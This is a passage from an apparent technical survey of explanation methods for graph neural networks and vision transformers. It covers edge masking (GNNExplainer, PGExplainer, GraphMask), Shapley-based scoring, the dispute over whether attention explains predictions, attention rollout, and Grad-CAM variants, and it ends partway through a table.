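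The size penalty adds a cut-off but doesn't restore the ranking. An edge stays only if its contribution, multiplied by $1 - \sigma(z)$, is greater than $\alpha$. For the edge that contributes 0.1, this product is about 0.011, so the edge stays at $\alpha = 0.005$, the value Ying and colleagues used, but is removed at $\alpha = 0.02$. With any size penalty, an edge that has no effect ends at 0, as does the edge that counts against the prediction. The entropy penalty doesn't restore the ranking either. Work by He and colleagues shows that on average it has no effect at the start, when the weights are near 0.5, and then speeds each weight toward 0 or 1, whichever way the first step moved it.

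Stopping the optimisation early wouldn't restore the ranking, because weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Ying and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

For deeper networks, the result requires the gradient of the output with respect to an edge's weight to keep the same sign as the weight goes from 0 to 1. The best weight is then 1 if the sign is positive and 0 if it is negative. The edge b–c in the earlier three-node network meets this condition because its gradient, $5 - 2w$, falls from 5 to 3 but stays positive. The proof leaves out the penalties and treats one edge at a time, so it doesn't cover edges whose effects depend on each other.

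In the sign-change experiment described earlier, the condition held for most edges in node classification but for almost none in graph classification. He and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer's masks with Positive Gradients, a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.998 on the one-layer task of counting red and blue neighbours and 0.847 in the four-layer infection network. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a mask that kept every edge would score 0.8 if 64 per cent of the edges had positive gradients.

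In graph classification, the masks still resembled the rule even though the condition usually failed. He and colleagues suggest this happens because the penalties push the mask toward few edges and values of 0 or 1. Plain edge gradients also beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets, which they suggest may be because GNNExplainer ignores the size of gradients.

A user can recover the negative evidence by running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class, as in the last column of the table. On the red and blue task, subtracting this reversed mask from the original gave an average similarity of 0.974 with the raw edge gradients. But each coloured neighbour counts about equally in that task, so recovering the signs was enough. In the example above, the subtraction would give 1, 1 and −1, so +2 and +0.1 would still look the same.

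### Training one network to mask many graphs

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. To describe a whole class, Ying and colleagues align the explanations of several nodes with that of a typical node and take the median. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, on many predictions at once. To explain the prediction for node $v$, it scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ from the final vectors that the GNN computed for all three:

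$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([h_i; h_j; h_v]\big), \qquad \hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + s_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

For a graph prediction, the formula leaves out $h_v$. Here $\epsilon$ is a random draw between 0 and 1, and $\hat{e}_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge in one sampled graph. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes this weight close to 0 or 1. With $s_{ij} = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the weight is 0.76 at $\tau = 1$ and above 0.9999 at $\tau = 0.1$. At a very low temperature, this edge would appear in 88 per cent of samples. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the GNN's predictions on the original and sampled graphs. At low temperatures, PGExplainer tests the GNN on graphs whose edges are almost fully present or absent, while GNNExplainer tests it on one average graph.

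PGExplainer has no feature mask. It also gives two edges the same score if their end nodes have the same final vectors, which already blend information from each node's neighbourhood. But once trained, it can score the edges of a new graph in one pass. Luo and colleagues report that it was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. The comparison includes the optimisation GNNExplainer needs for each graph but excludes PGExplainer's training, so the gain matters mainly to people with many predictions to explain.

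The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer teams disagree about what a correct explanation for a mutagenic molecule looks like. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer highlights a carbon ring along with the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. Luo and colleagues count a similar result as a failure because carbon rings appear in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. They prefer PGExplainer's answer, which picks out only the NO₂ groups. Both judgements rest on chemistry, so they measure whether an explanation is plausible but don't show whether the GNN used the ring.

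### Gates for each layer

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, also train a shared network but give each edge a separate gate in every layer. Their method, GraphMask, can therefore show when a message mattered. It replaces an unneeded message with a learned baseline vector $b^{(k)}$:

$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(k)} = g_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - g_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

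Here $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the message from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, and $g_{uv}^{(k)}$ is the gate. Replacing messages keeps their number constant, which matters because a GNN can be sensitive to a node's degree even when the content of a message is irrelevant. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the change in the output within a set limit. The gates use a probability distribution that can produce exact zeros, since even a small positive weight could let information through.

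The shared network is meant to prevent what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. A method that optimises a mask for one known prediction can find a small subgraph that happens to give the same answer, even if the model used much more of the graph. As a second safeguard, GraphMask computes each gate from only the node vectors and message at that layer, without using later layers or the final prediction. PGExplainer also shares its network across graphs, but it lacks the second safeguard because its network takes the GNN's final vectors as input.

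To measure the bias, the researchers trained a one-layer GNN on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges. The GNN learned to predict perfectly whether one colour, such as black, was more common than another, such as blue. This requires counting every black and blue edge, so the correct explanation contains all of them and no others.

| Method | Share of selected edges that the GNN used (%) | Share of used edges that the method selected (%) |
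|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. If the graph has five black edges and three blue ones, a single black edge is enough for the answer "more black". If black isn't more common, an empty graph gives the right answer. GNNExplainer therefore scored low because of its objective. It found a very small subgraph that preserved the prediction, as its loss and size penalty require, but such a subgraph doesn't show everything the model used.

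Schlichtkrull and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a three-layer GNN that answers questions by combining information from several documents. GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 per cent. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer 4.3 per cent of its total score, yet removing that layer's messages reduced accuracy by 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the top layer. Removing a whole layer may disrupt the model in other ways, but the gap between the two layers is hard to reconcile with GNNExplainer's scores.

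*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) proves that GraphMask's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input vectors, although that multiple can be large.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) considers only edge deletions. For each prediction, it uses gradients to learn a new matrix that switches off entries of the adjacency matrix (*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, 2022). In the star graph with five black edges and three blue ones, deleting two black edges is enough to change the answer. The counterfactual explanation has two edges, while the smallest subgraph that preserves the answer has one and the model used all eight. On three datasets, CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals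 for most predictions by deleting fewer than three edges on average, and at least 94 per cent of the deletions were correct according to the planted patterns. Some predictions have no such explanation. For example, if a star has no black edges, no deletion can make black more common. RCExplainer, a related method, looks for a set of edges whose removal changes the prediction robustly. According to *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it does this by modelling the GNN's decision regions, the areas in which graphs receive the same class.

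### Tree search and Shapley values

A mask with a size penalty handles redundancy badly. If either of two nitro groups is enough for a prediction, the mask can keep one and discard the other. Shapley values would give each group half of the credit, because they average a part's effect over many combinations of other parts. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values to score whole subgraphs.

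SubgraphX starts from the full graph and removes nodes step by step, which creates a tree of smaller and smaller subgraphs. Monte Carlo tree search selects which branches to follow, favouring those that have led to high scores while still trying some it has rarely visited. To score a subgraph, SubgraphX treats it as a single player in the Shapley calculation and estimates its average effect when combined with nearby nodes. It ignores nodes too far away for their messages to interact with the subgraph. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the method is unsuitable for large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially.

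Shapley values can also score individual nodes. Each node is a player, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the nodes in $S$ keep their features. The other nodes' features are set to a baseline value, but these nodes usually stay in the graph and still relay messages. Suppose three nodes form a path, a–b–c, and the output is 1 if a and c both have their features and 0 otherwise. Nodes a and c each get a Shapley value of 1/2. Node b gets 0 because its feature doesn't affect the output, even though b carries the messages between a and c.

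The Myerson value, named after the economist Roger Myerson, gives b credit for the connection. It assumes that players can cooperate only if they are connected through other members of their group. If a group $S$ splits into separate pieces, its worth is the sum of what the pieces achieve alone:

$$v^{G}(S) = \sum_{C \in S/G} v(C)$$

$S/G$ is the set of connected pieces of $S$, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of $v^G$. In the example, a and c are worth nothing without b, so only the full group is worth 1 and each node gets 1/3. This matches how a GNN works, since information can't pass between disconnected nodes. If removing a node also removes its edges, and the network's output is a sum over nodes, ordinary Shapley values already account for the connections and equal the Myerson values.

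The Myerson value requires the network's output only for connected groups of nodes. How much this reduces the computation depends on the shape of the graph. A path of 20 nodes has 210 connected groups out of more than a million groups in total, while a star of 20 nodes has over 524,000.

Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, compute ordinary Shapley values exactly by using the limited reach of message passing. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, first separates the output into the joint effects of groups of nodes:

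$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The joint effect $m(T)$ is the part of the output that appears only when all the nodes in $T$ are present. In the path example, $m(\{a, c\}) = 1$ and every other joint effect is zero. Each joint effect is split equally among the nodes in its set, and the Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the sum of node $i$'s shares. GraphSHAP-IQ can also report scores for pairs and larger groups, which would show that a and c matter only together.

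In an $L$-layer network, the nodes within $L$ steps of a node form its receptive field. If the network adds up the final node vectors and applies a linear output layer, nodes that never share a receptive field can't have a joint effect. The method can then skip every group that doesn't fit inside a single receptive field. For a chain of 30 atoms and a three-layer network, each receptive field contains at most seven atoms, so the method needs at most $30 \times 2^7 = 3{,}840$ evaluations instead of $2^{30}$.

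This argument fails if a nonlinear classifier follows the sum, because the classifier can create joint effects between any nodes in the graph. The saving also disappears when receptive fields cover most of the graph. Even exact scores depend on the choice of baseline.

### Dependence on the model and the seed

GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so two runs on a nonlinear network can end at different solutions. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied how much its feature scores vary. They trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs have randomly placed edges, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs with many neighbours.

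Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number (how deep it sits in a densely connected part of the graph). The researchers trained three architectures with one to four layers, then repeated the experiment with a different vector size and a different random seed. Every model in the main comparison classified the graphs perfectly, but the feature scores changed, sometimes drastically, with the architecture, number of layers, vector size and seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. The scores varied even more when the GNNs had to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, including airports and protein interactions.

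Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also expected degree to be the most important feature, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees. GNNExplainer often ranked neighbour degree and core number as high or higher, which isn't necessarily an error. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph joins with three edges, practically every node has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A model could therefore classify the graphs by core number and ignore degree. Comparing the rankings with theory tests their plausibility, and several solutions can give perfect accuracy.

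The seed result is ambiguous in a similar way. Changing the seed produced a new GNN as well as a new run of GNNExplainer, and the researchers acknowledge that either could have caused the difference. If the new GNN relies on other features, a faithful explanation should change too. Isolating the explainer's effect would require keeping the GNN fixed and rerunning only GNNExplainer. The study doesn't test edge masks, but it does show that feature scores from one trained model are a poor basis for general claims about what distinguishes two kinds of graph.

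Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds and measured how often the runs agreed on which edges to keep. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.65 for the question-answering model and 0.74 and 0.79 for two models that label the roles of words in a sentence. Agreement was well above chance, but the choice of some edges still depended on the seed.

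## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Masking and search methods must run a network many times to explain one prediction. Vision transformers and graph attention networks already compute attention weights when they make a prediction, so using those weights as importance scores takes almost no extra computation. For a vision transformer, the simplest map is the last layer's attention weights from the class token to the patches, averaged over the heads and laid over the image.

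There is a reasonable case for treating attention weights as an explanation. They are part of the model's own computation, unlike the coefficients of the linear model that LIME fits afterwards. They are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility. They also control what the class token receives in each layer, since a patch token with a weight of zero would add nothing to it. In work on graphs, Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used attention weights, averaged over layers, as a baseline explanation to compare with their own explainers.

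### The dispute over text models

The main argument about this began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

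Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for the same order. On film reviews from IMDb, attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, its average $\tau$ with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other than with attention, though Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion is the ground truth.

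Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb to about 0.65. This suggests that a large part of the problem is the mixing of information across words. In the recurrent network, $h_t$ can contain information from the whole review, so a weight on position $t$ isn't a weight on word $t$. Patch tokens have the same problem after the first layer of a vision transformer, as do node vectors after a round of message passing.

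Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, and the output often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output nearly the same, and often found them. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. There were exceptions, such as when a model predicted diabetes from a patient's record. In those cases a few words seemed decisive, and changing the weights changed the prediction.

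Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the network that computes attention, so no trained model had produced them. Such weights are also easy to find, because a two-class model reduces the text to one number, while an average IMDb review has 179 words whose weights can vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention could be one valid explanation among several.

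"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest was to train models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. We can learn little about attention in general by shuffling the weights of a model that doesn't need it. On the diabetes records, where attention did help, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

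Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the models with eight random seeds to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention was stable on one set of sentences but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, so the large differences Jain and Wallace found there are less striking.

For the third test, they trained an entire adversarial model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Finally, they gave each model's weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, to test whether the weights pointed to useful words. The table shows this network's F1 scores.

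| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short sentences (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training produces meaningful attention that an adversary can't easily imitate.

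But the adversarial model is also a problem for anyone who relies on attention. On IMDb its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original model's, and its attention was nearly as far from the original's as the distance measure allows. The simple network did worse with this model's weights than with equal weights. A user who had only this model would see accurate predictions and a misleading heatmap. The test also measures whether the weights help a different network, not whether they show what the model that produced them used. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, and defend it mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

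Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports studies of whether attention-based explanations help people understand a model, and argues against using attention as an explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure importance.

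### Why a weight is not a contribution

In self-attention, each patch contributes its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to a token's output. Suppose the class token divides its attention among three patches and everything after the attention layer is linear. Each value vector then adds a fixed amount to the class score per unit of attention weight.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value's effect on the class score | Contribution |
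|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The attention map would highlight patch A, but patch B contributes more than five times as much to the prediction. If B's value had an effect of −2.0 instead, B would be strong evidence against the class, but its weight would still be 0.2.

The example also shows why alternative weights are easy to find. The contributions add up to 0.52, and weights of 0, 0.013 and 0.987 give practically the same total. A heatmap of those weights would show almost nothing except patch C.

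One partial remedy, which *Order in the Court* credits to Kobayashi and colleagues, considers both the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors. Patch B would rank higher under this method if its value vector is long. But a length is never negative, so it can't show that a patch counts against the prediction. A long vector may also point in a direction the classifier ignores.

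### Attention rollout and attention flow

Another complication is that a vision transformer has many attention layers, while the text models had one. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention through all the layers back to the input tokens. They developed both for text, and others later applied them to images.

Attention rollout first averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, which gives $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$. It then mixes this matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

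$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \hat{A}^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The class token's row of the final matrix $R^{(L)}$ contains one score per patch.

A two-layer model with a class token and two patches, p and q, shows the effect. In the second layer, the class token gives p a weight of 0.8 and q a weight of 0.2. In the first layer, p and q both attend only to q, and the class token attends equally to p and q. Last-layer attention would rank p first. After the half-and-half mixing, the class token's second-layer weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for p and 0.1 for q. Tracing these back through the first layer gives

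$$p: \; 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.325, \qquad q: \; 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.425$$

The class token's own starting vector gets the remaining 0.25. Rollout ranks q first because p's token already contained information from q when the class token attended to it.

This is the sum over walks from linear graph networks, but it omits the learned matrices and the starting features and keeps only the product of the weights. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that the method assumes layers combine the identities of the input tokens linearly, in proportion to attention.

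Attention flow treats the same network of weights as a system of pipes, in which each weight is a capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the class token. The narrowest pipe limits the flow along each route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along it. In the example, q scores 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.75 and p scores 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. Rollout ranks them in the same order but with a larger relative gap, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that it gives more focused patterns.

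Both methods agreed more closely than raw attention did with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out words. But for one of the models, both methods and raw attention agreed very little with the gradients. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance. They also left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow, and *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models for the same reason. Most work on images uses rollout.

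Rollout and flow account for mixing between layers, but they ignore the value vectors, so a patch can score highly even when its values contribute almost nothing. Their scores are never negative, so they can't mark evidence against a class. They also don't use the class score, so if a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog".

Averaging over the heads discards more information. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, and later layers use only what the second head delivers. The average is 0.5, but the weight that matters is 0.1. The fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is also a convention. If attention adds a short vector to a token's much longer one, the token keeps most of its old content, and rollout overstates the mixing. Finally, the formula omits the feed-forward networks (MLPs) between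 the attention layers, which can amplify, cancel or reverse what attention brings in.

Gradient-weighted variants of rollout and relevance methods such as AttnLRP try to put some of this information back.

### Attention in graph networks

A graph attention network (GAT) computes attention only between neighbours. In the original design, node $v$ gives its neighbour $u$ the weight

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{u'} \exp(s_{vu'})}, \qquad s_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a \cdot [W h_v; W h_u]\big)$$

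The sum runs over $v$'s neighbours and $v$ itself, because each node has a self-loop. The matrix $W$ and vector $a$ are learned, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The node then adds up the vectors $W h_u$, weighted by $\alpha_{vu}$.

Researchers have usually scored an edge by averaging its attention weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this ignores where the edge sits in the computation. They use the computation tree, which redraws the computation graph with the target node at the root and a separate copy of each node for every route from it to the root.

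In one example, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27 in a graph that simulates an infection. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, which average to 0.575. But the first-layer message must also pass through node 27's self-loop in the second layer, which has a weight of 0.25, so the message's effective weight is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

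Averaging over layers does worse on distant edges. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average would be 0.9, much higher than that of the edge from 40 to 27. But its first-layer message is scaled by the second-layer weight of 0.25 on the way to node 27, and its second-layer message reaches node 40 too late to affect node 27. Averaging also gives an edge the same score for every target node, including nodes that the edge can't reach.

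The number of neighbours also distorts the average. A node's attention weights sum to 1 across itself and its neighbours, so if all the weights are equal, each is 0.5 for a node with one neighbour and 0.01 for a node with 99. Edges into nodes with few neighbours can therefore look important simply because the total is split among fewer edges.

Shin and colleagues' correction, GATT, multiplies each weight by the weights that come after it on the way to the target, and adds up the results:

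$$\phi^{v}_{i \to j} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj} \, A^{(m)}_{ji}$$

Here $\phi^{v}_{i \to j}$ is the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for a prediction about node $v$, and $A^{(m)}_{ji}$ is the weight that $j$ gives $i$ in layer $m$. The product in brackets covers every route from $j$ to $v$ through the remaining layers. No layers remain after the last one, so in that layer only edges that end at $v$ count. The edge from 40 to 27 gets 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, and the edge from 70 to 40 in the variation above gets 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

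The researchers tested GATT on two- and three-layer GATs and on the newer GATv2. They compared its faithfulness with that of layer-wise averages and random scores on seven real datasets, and also used synthetic graphs with known explanations. They report large improvements over averaging throughout, and on the infection graph GATT highlighted the actual path of infection but averaging did not. Removing either part of the method, the multiplication by later weights or the summing over repeated appearances, made the results worse. GATT needs no training, gives the same answer every time, and ran up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer when scoring edges for 10,000 nodes.

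Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are highly explainable if users process the weights properly. The results are good evidence that averaging made attention look less useful as an explanation than it is, but a layer-wise average is a weak baseline. GATT is close to rollout for edges and has the same gaps. It leaves out the vectors $W h_u$, so it can't distinguish an edge that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. In the earlier task of counting red and blue neighbours, a GAT that gave every neighbour equal weight could still predict correctly, since the colours are in the features. GATT would then score all the edges the same, whereas edge gradients would separate the two colours. The formula also takes one attention matrix per layer, so a network with several heads still needs a way to combine their matrices.

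### Tests on vision transformers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared several explanations of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer they trained to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They scored each explanation by setting pixels to zero, from most to least important, and recording the probability of the predicted class throughout. The deletion score is the average of that probability. A lower score is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly.

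Rollout scored 0.211 on average over three training seeds, final-layer attention 0.367 and Grad-CAM 0.492, where lower is better. For one seed, Jia and colleagues also deleted pixels in random order, which scored 0.480 compared with 0.221 for rollout. Attention therefore identified pixels that this model used, and combining all 12 layers through rollout worked much better than using only the last.

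The Grad-CAM result is harder to interpret. Comparing rollout with Grad-CAM, Jia and colleagues attribute about 42 per cent of rollout's advantage to its use of the model's own attention and 52 per cent to its use of many layers. But one of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny, which is what Grad-CAM would produce if they applied it after the last layer, where patch tokens have no gradient. If they also applied it there in the test, its score of 0.492 reflects that choice, and the 42 per cent means little as a measure of attention's contribution.

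On ViT-Tiny, RISE scored 0.093 with 4,000 random masks per image, while rollout scored 0.221. Lower is better, so rollout had missed a good deal of what the model relied on. Rollout's score also depended on how the researchers removed pixels, and it rose to 0.693 when they blurred them instead of setting them to zero. They suggest that setting pixels to zero erases a defect, because zero is the background value on these maps, while blurring can leave enough of the defect for the model to recognise.

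The researchers repeated the comparison on MVTec, a set of photographs of intact and defective products. On the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny with rollout had scored better than three other models explained with Grad-CAM. On MVTec, it scored worst of the four at 0.770, while the best pair scored 0.413 (lower is better). Rollout still did better than final-layer attention (0.857), but worse than RISE (0.656). The rollout maps overlapped with the actual defects more than the maps from the other three pairs did, so the most plausible maps of the four were also the least faithful by this measure.

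The experiments on the two datasets differed in several ways. For MVTec, the researchers started from models already trained on ordinary photographs, used a single seed, and got a ViT-Tiny that was less accurate than the other models. They acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal. The test itself may also have contributed, because all the test images showed defective products, and a black patch on a photograph of a metal nut could look like a defect. The probability of "defective" might then stay high whichever pixels are blacked out first.

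The reversal means that a good score for rollout on one task is no reason to trust it on another, even with the same architecture. Anyone who relies on attention maps needs to test them on their own trained model and data. The comparisons within ViT-Tiny were more consistent, with RISE beating rollout and rollout beating final-layer attention on both datasets.

Even combining layers may not always help. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It removed patches by blocking attention to them. Rollout scored 0.413 and last-layer attention 0.407, almost the same, while random order scored 0.512 (lower is better). Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of rollout tied for best at 0.336.

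Poolpol and colleagues then averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, so that the result, like an attention map, was not specific to any class. Its score worsened to 0.475, behind both attention maps. The averaged version also uses absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not be the only reason the score worsened. Still, much of Grad-CAM's lead seems to have come from class-specific information, which attention weights can't provide without some signal from the class score.

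## How is credit carried backward through a vision transformer?

Attention weights are the same whichever class we want to explain. Other methods start from the score of one class and trace it backward to the patches, using either gradients or relevance propagation. Three operations in a transformer make this difficult: the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, and layer normalisation.

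### Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens

Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out like the image. To get them from a vision transformer, we drop the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as one feature map.

Because the patch tokens have no gradient after the last layer, Nishankar and colleagues apply Grad-CAM at the normalisation at the start of the last block. The class token has not yet collected information from the patches through their keys and values there, so the patch tokens' gradients are generally not zero.

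In the earlier example with three patches, suppose the last block has one attention head, its attention weights stay constant, and everything after it is linear. The gradient at each patch is then its attention weight times a vector that is the same for every patch. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the patches, so the scores don't depend on the individual weights. Each patch's score in the resulting map is a third of its value's effect on the class score.

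| Patch | Attention weight | Value's effect on the class score | Contribution | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Unlike the attention map, Grad-CAM correctly ranks B first, but it puts C far above A because it doesn't account for how little the class token attended to C. In a real model, changing a token also changes its key, which adds another term to the gradient.

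"Grad-CAM" also refers to a different method. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that weights the last layer's attention map by its gradient. Two studies that report Grad-CAM results for the same vision transformer may therefore have tested different methods.

In newer designs such as Swin and PVT, Grad-CAM can use the last feature map as it would in a CNN. But that map has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves visible blocks in the heatmap. Nishankar and colleagues found the same blocks in models with and without Swin's shifted windows, so the coarse grid is the likely cause.

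EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less computation, and Grad-CAM often misses the object there. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a partly different team, attributes this to the lack of a final spatial map, but the benchmark found a 7 by 7 map. On 20 images, the benchmark also found that feature strength varied across the map about half as much as in Swin (0.29 compared with 0.56). A flatter map gives Grad-CAM less information about where the object is.

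### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by giving each location its own weight before combining the gradients:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f / (\partial A^k_{ij})^2}{2\,\partial^2 f / (\partial A^k_{ij})^2 + \big(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\big)\, \partial^3 f / (\partial A^k_{ij})^3}$$

Here $A^k$ is a feature map and $f$ is the class score. The trouble comes from the denominator, which can approach zero.

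In the original Grad-CAM++ for CNNs, the second and third derivatives are proportional to $g^2$ and $g^3$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient. If $S$ is the sum of the map's activations, the weight simplifies to $1/(2 + gS)$. After a ReLU, $S$ can't be negative, and the method uses only positive gradients, so the denominator is at least 2. But token entries in a vision transformer can be negative. The weight is 100 when $gS$ is −1.99 and −100 when it is −2.01, so a tiny change in the image can reverse a feature map's influence.

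The benchmark's Max-Sensitivity scores, where lower means more stable, show large differences between architectures.

| Model | How it mixes information | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.273 | 0.189 |
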